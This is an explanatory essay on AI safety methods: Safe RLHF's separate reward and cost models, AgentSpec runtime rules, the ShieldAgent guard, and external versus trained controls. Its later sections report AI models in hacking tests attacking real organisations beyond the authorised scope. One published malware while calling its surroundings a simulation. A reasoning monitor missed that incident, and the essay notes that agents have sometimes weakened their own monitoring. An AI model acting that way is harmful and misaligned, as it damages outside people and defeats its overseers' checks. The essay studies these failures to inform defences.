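The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score becomes the reward for training the language model. A single score is a problem when the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A full answer follows the request better and a refusal is safer, so a person who can record only one preference has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more.

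Safe RLHF collects the two judgements separately. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model then learns to maximise reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. A Lagrange multiplier determines how heavily cost counts against reward, and it changes during training, as it did for the delivery robot.

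Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small language model. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded to the training questions. The share of harmful answers on a test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to preferring its answer about 89% of the time.

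The new questions and labels probably account for part of that improvement. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence for the learned multiplier. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the learned multiplier, according to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that judged the answers.

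Because the limit applies to the average, nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 can offset one harmful answer with a cost of 5. Dai and colleagues would have liked every answer to meet the limit, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. The cost is also only a prediction. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so a language model can still give harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe.

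Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and adds a high-probability guarantee. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also handle images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, although Dai and colleagues got poor results with theirs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a low average cost should be less likely to satisfy it.

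A learned cost score is one network's prediction of how crowdworkers would judge another network's text for harm to people. It doesn't measure harm to the model, so it is not evidence that the model feels pain. Safe RLHF uses the score during training, and the trained model then answers without it.

Dai and colleagues worked only with single answers in a conversation, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, such as finding a mug, filling it with water, finding a laptop and pouring.

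### Sandboxes, permissions and runtime rules

A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment that keeps an agent's actions from reaching other systems. *Tool permissions* are narrower, and might let an agent read a customer database but not change it. A simple permission to send money can't distinguish a transfer to the user's son Bob from a transfer to a new colleague called Bob.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses the two Bobs to explain a system of rules that software checks just before each action. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In this example, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other rules stop the task or carry out a preset action. Some tell the model to think again, which leaves the decision with the agent. Unlike the shield for the hot-water tank,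 this system doesn't work out which early steps would make a later violation unavoidable.

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky requests, 30 of each of 25 kinds. The first protection was the model's own training, and the agent tried to run code for only 422 of the requests. It refused every request to delete sensitive files but went along with all 30 requests for code that used predictable cryptography. The training seems to have worked best on requests that sounded bad.

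The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, a figure that seems to exclude two kinds of request where the agent's code lacked the flaw it had been told to include. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, about one in six.

A second test used an agent that directs a household robot. Without the rules, it completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, and 29% of those that risked a fire. With the rules, it completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Rules that prevent harm can also block safe tasks. For example, one rule stops the robot from pouring water onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. This protects a laptop, but it also stops the robot from filling a dog's water bowl if nobody listed the bowl.

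Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, which makes the perfect score on hazards less impressive. They also had o1, an older OpenAI model, write rules from a few examples, and those rules caught 71% of the household hazards in new cases.

### A guard that is itself a language model

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to turn companies' existing policies on what staff and software may do into rules in temporal logic, the notation that Alshiekh and colleagues used for their shields. Before an agent takes an action, a second agent looks up the relevant rules, gathers evidence on whether the action would break them, and runs a formal check. The rules carry learned weights because the language model gets some of them wrong and enforcing them all strictly would block too much.

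Chen and colleagues tested the guard on recorded sessions of an agent using websites, including many that they had sabotaged with known attacks. It identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe sessions. Most of its alarms could still be false in ordinary use, where nearly all sessions are safe. If 10 sessions in 1,000 were unsafe and the guard caught 9 of them, it would also flag about 48 of the 990 safe ones, so about five alarms in six would be false.

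The guard did less well alongside a working agent, where it gave feedback on each step. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a policy. On a map site, the share rose from 67.9% to 80.5%.

### When the barrier was missing

In 2026, models made by the AI company Anthropic broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents across seven test runs. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine in a fictional scenario. A mistake in the set-up had left the model connected to the internet, although its prompt stated that it had no access.

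| Layer | What it was supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Keep every action inside the exercise | A misconfiguration left it open to the internet |
| Instructions | Tell the model where it was and what its task was | They wrongly ruled out internet access and didn't say which systems it could attack |
| Safeguards against hacking | Block dangerous actions in released products | They were off, as is standard in tests of hacking ability |
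| Trained judgement | Keep the model from harming real systems | The models explained away signs that the systems were real, or assumed that they were allowed to attack them |

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic tested that explanation by restarting the model from points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, which saw the same evidence piece by piece without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

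So the model could interpret the evidence, but being in the middle of a task seems to have biased it towards any interpretation that let it continue. Mythos 5 had no signal that served the function Gwern assigns to pain. It could recognize that it was doing harm only through its own reasoning, and no outside check was running to correct it.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable over the network. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was working in a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most reruns it carried on.

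Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to a simulation. It now says it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

An intact barrier would probably have been enough to prevent this, and Anthropic believes that none of it would have happened on an isolated network. But the other layers were weak partly because of a false assumption that the network was closed. Running a model without its safeguards seems reasonable on a closed network. The prompt also included this assumption, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake.

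Trained judgement can also fail when testers deliberately give a model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this with Mythos 5 in its hacking tests, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

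Failures this serious seem to be rare across Anthropic's testing and training. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. This is only mildly reassuring, because a first scan found signs of internet access in just 9.2 million of them.

### Would other checks have caught it?

Anthropic also ran its current safeguards on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The hacking filters that come with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. A filter from its programming product, Claude Code, would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event caught the other two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it relied on the model's reasoning and also classified the environment as simulated.

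The monitor failed much as the filter on the wet loading dock did. A check that relies on the agent's account of where it is can repeat the agent's mistake. The successes are also easier to achieve in hindsight, when the developers know what to look for. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so a check must be accurate and the agent must not be able to tamper with it.

Newer models do better but still fail often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on a real network.

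Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but more alignment training reduced it on a separate test. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. Those checks had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Anthropic added one afterwards, much as families of children who cannot feel pain make many of their rules after an injury. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the changes Anthropic has made since, including more monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testers.

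### Authority outside the model or judgement inside it

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human authority first. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) says that a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement is the right instruction for an exercise with no permitted solution. But a model follows the code only if its training succeeds, so the code on its own still depends on trained judgement.

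In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He would treat a model like a powerful employee who may mean well but can still make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He therefore argues that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside it, where it cannot bypass them. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) counts seven rules in his proposal, including the emergency brake.

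Nadella accepts that models can usefully test one another, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model watching another. The monitor that Mythos 5 persuaded is an example. ShieldAgent only partly solves this problem, because its final check is formal but language models supply the rules and much of the evidence.

Anthropic agrees that secure infrastructure is necessary but says it will only ever be one layer, and that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". This is desirable because people misconfigure barriers, as they did here, and because a useful agent needs permission to do things that can cause harm. If a company lets an agent write to its customers, a rule can limit who receives the emails, but it can't easily separate honest emails from misleading ones.

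These positions are compatible, since Nadella sets alignment aside without dismissing it, but they differ on which layer to rely on most. For now the evidence favours the outside barrier wherever someone can build one, because a model that does serious harm in 30% of such tests is a poor final safeguard. Better judgement in the model still reduces the damage when the barrier fails. If the simulated rates held on a real network and a mistake exposed ten such runs, about three would be harmful with the newer models, compared with eight with Mythos 5.
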